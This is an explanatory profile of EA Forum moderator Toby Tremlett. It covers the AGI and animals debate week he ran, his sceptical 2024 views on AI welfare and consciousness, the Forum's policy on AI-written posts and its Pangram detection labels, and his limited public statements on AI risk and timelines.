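Tremlett then asked users to help him fix the wording, including whether "sentient beings" should cover digital minds and what would count as AI going well. He offered three versions, and Jim Buhler found a problem with each. The first was whether animals would benefit more from work on a good transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or from work on AI for animal welfare. Buhler expected everyone to give the same answer. The second was whether AGI would value animal welfare, but Buhler thought what mattered was what happens to the animals. The third was whether animals would fare badly without extra work on their behalf, and Buhler worried that everyone would just agree to do some extra work. EdoArad advised leaving digital minds out and asking about the world instead of about what people should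 do, since questions close to real decisions make people defend the views they already hold. Tremlett liked this because, ideally, he wanted someone to settle a crux and only afterwards realise that it ought to affect their priorities.

On 6 March, in *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, Tremlett settled on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals", and defined "probably" as 70%. He thought nobody should agree with the statement if it left out that word. But a commenter called Zach pointed out that a threshold doesn't work on a sliding scale. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% should vote no and someone who thinks it is 80% should vote yes, so the middle of the slider has no meaning. Tremlett dropped "probably" so that a weaker vote could express uncertainty. Not everyone noticed the change, and near the end of the week Michael Dickens, who put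 the chance at about 70%, was still asking whether he should vote in the exact middle.

The debate ran from 23 to 29 March and produced 18 dedicated posts. In the thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), many of the doubters argued that technology has historically been good for people and terrible for farmed animals. Erich Grunewald expected this to reverse eventually, as alternatives to meat become cheaper and better. Others thought the answer depended on wild animals, which are far more numerous, and on whether humans would take them to other planets. *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, Tremlett's selection of five posts, includes one in which Hannah McKay argues against assuming that AGI would solve cultivated meat, and another in which Simon Eckerström Liedholm puts the chance of a good outcome for animals at 30%.

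Steven Rouk described the final vote as leaning slightly towards disagreement, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap at "mostly agree". By Tremlett's own standard, this was a better split than in October 2024. But it is hard to say what the voters disagreed about, because Tremlett had deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined, expecting their meaning to be part of the argument. Lee Wall, a guest at *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), warned that this would produce a lot of false disagreement. Wall wouldn't say that AGI had gone well for humans if it locked in today's values or concentrated power in a few hands, and excluding those futures removes many of the ways it could go badly for animals. Votes near the middle are just as hard to interpret. Buhler voted 0%, the neutral point, because he thought nobody had good grounds to expect either outcome.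 Peter Wildeford also ended up somewhere in the middle, but he was hedging between two readings of the statement.

On 14 April, Tremlett asked for feedback for a retrospective he was writing, saying he gets so little that any one comment had a relatively high chance of changing how he runs the event. Laing answered that Tremlett had run it fine, but that the topic rested on too many assumptions for strong arguments and was better suited to musing. He also found the vetoes discouraging, and advised Tremlett either to run whatever topic wins a poll or to let the Forum team choose. Tremlett mentions no debate week on either vetoed topic in his quick takes up to late August 2026.

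## What has he said about AI?

Tremlett made the case for holding his first debate when he announced it, and he also voted in it. In *My current takes on AI Welfare*, posted on 1 July 2024, the day AI welfare week opened, Tremlett (2024) started out weakly disagreeing that AI welfare should be a priority for effective altruism. He was too uncertain to say whether work on AI welfare would do good or harm, and he listed his cruxes so that readers could try to change his mind.

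### Whether AI welfare is worth working on

He doubted that anyone could find out, even in principle, whether a digital mind is conscious. He accepted that animals may be conscious, partly because they behave like conscious humans in many ways, such as avoiding harmful stimuli and responding to anaesthetics. They also share our evolutionary history, which makes it more likely that similar behaviour has a similar cause. AI systems have a very different history, and developers have reasons to make them act in ways people like. A system could therefore behave as if it were conscious through some other mechanism, without experiencing anything.

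Bradford Saad, who works in philosophy of mind, asked Tremlett what he would claim about animals but not, even in theory, about AI. Saad also asked whether behaviour, history and incentives mattered in themselves or only as clues to the mechanism. If they are only clues, we could in theory skip them and examine an AI system's mechanism directly. We would still need a theory of which mechanisms produce experience, and Tremlett didn't expect to get one. His position rested on his belief that philosophy of mind doesn't make much progress and that a convincing science of consciousness is unlikely.

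Saad replied that the field seems from the inside to make a lot of progress, but that it is large, noisy and uncoordinated, and puts only a small part of its effort into research directly relevant to AI welfare. If that's right, the lack of visible progress is weak evidence of what a deliberate effort could achieve. But this is one insider's impression, and Saad gave no examples. Tremlett didn't reply in the thread.

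Another user, Ebenezer Dukakis, suggested training an AI on data that excludes everything people have written about consciousness, then seeing whether it still claims to have experiences. Dukakis conceded that either result could mislead. The system might work out how to talk about experience from the remaining text, or it might have experiences and, like some animals, be unable to report them.

Tremlett also worried that a successful campaign for AI welfare could be a disaster if people gave AI systems a moral status comparable to their own and the systems felt nothing. In the short term, treating them nicely might use resources that could have sped up technology that helps people and animals. In the long term, the world might fill with digital minds that claim to be happy but aren't conscious, which he calls "a world devoid of value".

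The opposite mistake, mistreating huge numbers of systems that do feel, could also be terrible, and the post doesn't compare the two risks. The worry is also a stronger argument against campaigning than against research. If a false belief in AI consciousness could leave the future without value, finding out whether AI systems are conscious would be worth a lot, if that is possible.

But Tremlett doubted that research would affect what people do, and he argued this as a dilemma. If most people use AI systems that act as if they were conscious and form close relationships with their users, the public will care about AI welfare because of what it sees, and will keep caring even if a study finds that the systems feel nothing. If the real signs of consciousness are hidden from users and only research could find them, people who consider AI consciousness very implausible will ignore the research.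 Research would matter most if the evidence were hidden and advocates still won over the public, which he thought pretty unlikely.

He named the two assumptions the dilemma depends on. One is that research won't inspire a popular movement if it takes a while to explain. The other is that AI welfare has to be popular before anyone will enforce it.

Jonas Hallgren, a Forum user, challenged the assumption about popularity. He argued that advocates could get AI companies to hire consciousness researchers, get governments to set up think tanks and pass laws, and develop technical tests for consciousness, much as people had already done for AI safety. Tremlett called this a great point that might change his mind, but replied that companies might run such tests voluntarily only until they became too costly. After that, only legislation would keep the tests going, and he thought passing it would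 require public pressure. He added that safety testing was arguably already in this position.

Hallgren suggested that if 80% to 90% of experts were convinced, public opinion would follow. Tremlett replied that when agricultural interests oppose a reform, for example, politicians have to see that voters care about the animals, because "We don't live in technocracies". He acknowledged that experts have more say over minor or symbolic laws.

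Tremlett is probably right about expensive rules, but Hallgren's plan could still achieve a lot while the tests are cheap. The dilemma also leaves out how research could help a public that already cares. People who want to treat an AI system well need to know what is good for it, and the system's own cheerful text may be a poor guide.

That afternoon Tremlett said he would move his vote to be "a bit less sceptical". He and Hallgren had been arguing about whether expert opinion spreads, but he said much of his disagreement came from doubting that we could know whether AI is conscious, and added, "I don't endorse the level of scepticism I hold." So he changed his vote because he distrusted his own temperament, and Hallgren hadn't really refuted any of the three arguments.

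He was still sceptical that December, when Alfredo Parra told him the question had become tractable. Parra argued that if no one can find a binding mechanism in digital computers, or explain how they could have one, that would be strong evidence that they aren't conscious. Binding is the way separate sensations such as colour and shape come together in a single experience. Tremlett answered that he couldn't tell how far his own experiences were bound together, or what would be different if they weren't. He asked why a binding mechanism should be any easier to investigate than consciousness. Parra pointed to cases where binding breaks down, such as integrative agnosia, in which people can't put the parts of a face together.

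Tremlett doesn't appear to have published a view on AI consciousness or AI welfare since then. But in June 2026 he recommended *No ghost in the machine*, an essay by the researcher Fin Moorhouse, on the page for *Will there be an intelligence explosion?*, an episode of the podcast he hosts with Frances Lorenz. *No ghost in the machine* argues for a non-realist view of consciousness, which would undercut much of Tremlett's 2024 post. Non-realists deny, roughly, that inner experience is a further fact beyond everything a mind does. If they are right, a world of happy-seeming machines can't be secretly empty in the way Tremlett feared. He says only that the essay is underrated and worth reading, which doesn't show that he agrees with it.

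### What AGI would mean for animals

Tremlett made his clearest comment about AGI during the debate week he organised in March 2026. He had declined to define the term, but when he voted he was "very uncertain" and said that his answer depended on which kind of AGI was most likely (Tremlett, 2026, *AGI & Animals*).

If AGI mainly makes the economy more productive, he expects animals to fare worse for a while and then better, as incentives keep pushing farming away from animals. If it is an uncontrollable superintelligence, he gives his expectations no weight and his vote is "a settled 0%". He presumably meant the neutral point of the slider, as Jim Buhler did, not that animals would have no chance. If people can control the superintelligence, he thinks animals might fare worst, because human preferences, judged by what people do, haven't been great for them so far.

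The claim about controlled superintelligence is the most surprising of these, since many people in AI safety would count control as success. Others in the thread expected the opposite. Kevin Xia, whose comment had inspired the topic, thought factory farming was more likely to disappear incidentally if the change was extreme. The user OscarD argued that when intelligence is very cheap, today's trade-offs will matter less than what people ultimately value, and that more people value animals' welfare than their suffering. Most people who buy cheap chicken aren't trying to make chickens suffer, so their shopping may be a poor guide to what they would do with a superintelligence. Tremlett didn't develop the point, but he could reply that abundance also removes the pressure to be efficient, so people who like real meat could keep farming animals however wasteful it was.

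He argued in *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* that the question of what AGI means for animals is "extremely neglected" because relatively few people take seriously the idea that AGI could transform the world. Almost none of them think about how to improve what follows, and those who do concentrate on humans or digital minds. Alignment researchers aim to make AGI follow human values, but those values don't necessarily include concern for animal suffering, so even an aligned AGI might leave animal farming in place or help people take wild animals to other planets. He admitted that all of effective altruism's extra effort might still belong elsewhere, but said that the number of animals and the lack of serious thought about them justified a week debating the alternative.

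Neglect is a good reason to study a question if more thought can help answer it. Nick Laing doubted that it could in this case, because the answer depended on too many earlier uncertain developments. Tremlett's own comment partly supports Laing, since Tremlett had no useful expectations at all about an uncontrolled superintelligence. He was more enthusiastic about Aidan Kankyoku's practical version of the question, which was whether to do AI work specifically for animals or trust the usual alignment efforts to take care of them.

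### Posts written by AI

Tremlett has had to take a firmer position on AI's effect on the Forum itself. The rules he published on 7 May 2026 required authors to disclose at the top of a post if a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had written much of it. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) present this as a "liberal" middle course. Francis wrote the first draft, so Tremlett's replies to comments are the best guide to his own thinking.

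He rejected a ban because LLMs help some authors express their ideas, and some readers are happy to read the result. He was surprised by how many people felt this way in a poll by Laing, though another moderator pointed out that some voters were imagining an AI that wrote as well as a human. He also rejected leaving everything to karma. He had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas among "fluff and repetition", which readers discover only after spending time on them. Vasco Grilo thought readers could skim such posts and downvote them, but this is harder when a post looks good at first.

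The policy recommends some uses of AI, such as finding statistics and then checking the sources, asking for feedback on a draft, or correcting the grammar of someone writing in a second language. It also recommends writing a post with an LLM over many rounds, if the post "turns out good". It discourages giving an LLM an outline and publishing the result unedited.

Most of the objections were about the disclosure. A user named Austin said that putting it at the top was awful, because the first line of an essay should be a hook. Tremlett replied that it was there for the reader, who might otherwise read half a post before learning that an LLM had written it. Austin, speaking as a reader, answered that the warning box was scaring people into disclosing even copy-editing, which the policy didn't require.

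Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that a notice at the top implied something was wrong with the post. He said authors might avoid AI just to escape the notice, even if their posts got worse, and that the policy glossed over this tension. Tremlett confirmed that he had partly wanted to slightly discourage the use of AI for final drafts. He expected this to make posts worse only rarely, and added that readers might one day prefer to know that an AI had checked a post.

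Brad West asked why drafting should matter so much. An author can put an AI's mistaken research into their own words without having to disclose anything, while someone who has checked every claim and reworked the text with an AI many times has to add a notice. Laing replied that half the value of a forum is knowing that he is talking to a person, and that readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't tell who wrote the words. That is a good reason for disclosure, but Tremlett is mostly concerned with wasted time. If the aim is to save readers' time, West has a point, because human writers can waste it too.

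On 3 July Tremlett dropped the requirement. The Forum now scans every post with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and labels those it finds to be partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Comments and quick takes get no label. Tremlett said he made the change because some people were adding notices they didn't need, and some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text. Moderators had already been using Pangram to settle such cases and had found it "remarkably accurate".

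He gave no error rate, so the evidence for that is the moderators' experience. But he allowed for mistakes in three ways. The labels cover broad bands of scores, he set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would go unlabelled, and authors can dispute a label. Authors can also see the label while a post is still a draft, so a determined author could keep rewording the post until the label disappears.

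The labels solve Austin's problem, since authors get their first line back, and they resemble the very short usage label that Cotton-Barratt suggested in May. They don't help West at all, because Pangram analyzes the wording and can't detect whether anyone checked the facts. As a result, the policy now depends even more on who did the drafting.

Tremlett is willing to use AI in his own work. By autumn 2026, the Forum had multiple-choice polls that he had coded with Claude and the site's developer had reviewed. Around the same time, he was considering comment word count as a rough measure of discussion quality, with the qualification "ignoring AI".

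### Risk and timelines

Tremlett doesn't appear to have said publicly when he expects AGI or how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is. His contributions to the AI safety textbook were about ethics and law, so they give little indication of his views on either question.

*The World Can Be Better*, Tremlett's podcast with Lorenz, could mislead anyone looking for his opinions on AI. Its feed credits him with an August 2025 episode in which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, explains why people worry about AI, and an April 2026 episode in which the writer Andy Masley disputes the idea that AI is draining our water. Both were almost certainly Lorenz's alone, because a single host describes each in the first person and Tremlett called the Moorhouse interview in June 2026 "our first co-hosted episode". The Moorhouse episode covers the intelligence explosion, the idea that rapidly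 improving AI could speed up technological and social progress, but its description gives only the guest's position.

He was similarly careful with a newcomer to the Forum who was considering further study. Toby said the answer depended mostly on the person's views about AI. He said many people who work on AI are "in a sprint" to get things done before it becomes too powerful to affect, and someone who agrees with them might be too late if they spend two to six more years in education. He didn't say whether he agrees with them.

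In July 2026 he opened a thread on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it. In the thread, Tremlett (2026) said he had read only a bit of the scenario and wasn't sharing any takes yet. When a user called huw asked who such documents were for, Tremlett guessed that politicians' staffers read them and that writing them makes people more likely to be asked for advice. He doubted that Bernie Sanders would have interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo hadn't written the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. He also hoped that politicians would soon be looking for more comprehensive plans for AI, and thought *AI 2040* might influence legislation.

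In 2024 he doubted that research that takes a while to explain could get AI welfare enforced, because he thought it wouldn't inspire a popular movement. By 2026 he could imagine a long, detailed document reaching legislators through their staff, which is similar to the route Hallgren had proposed.
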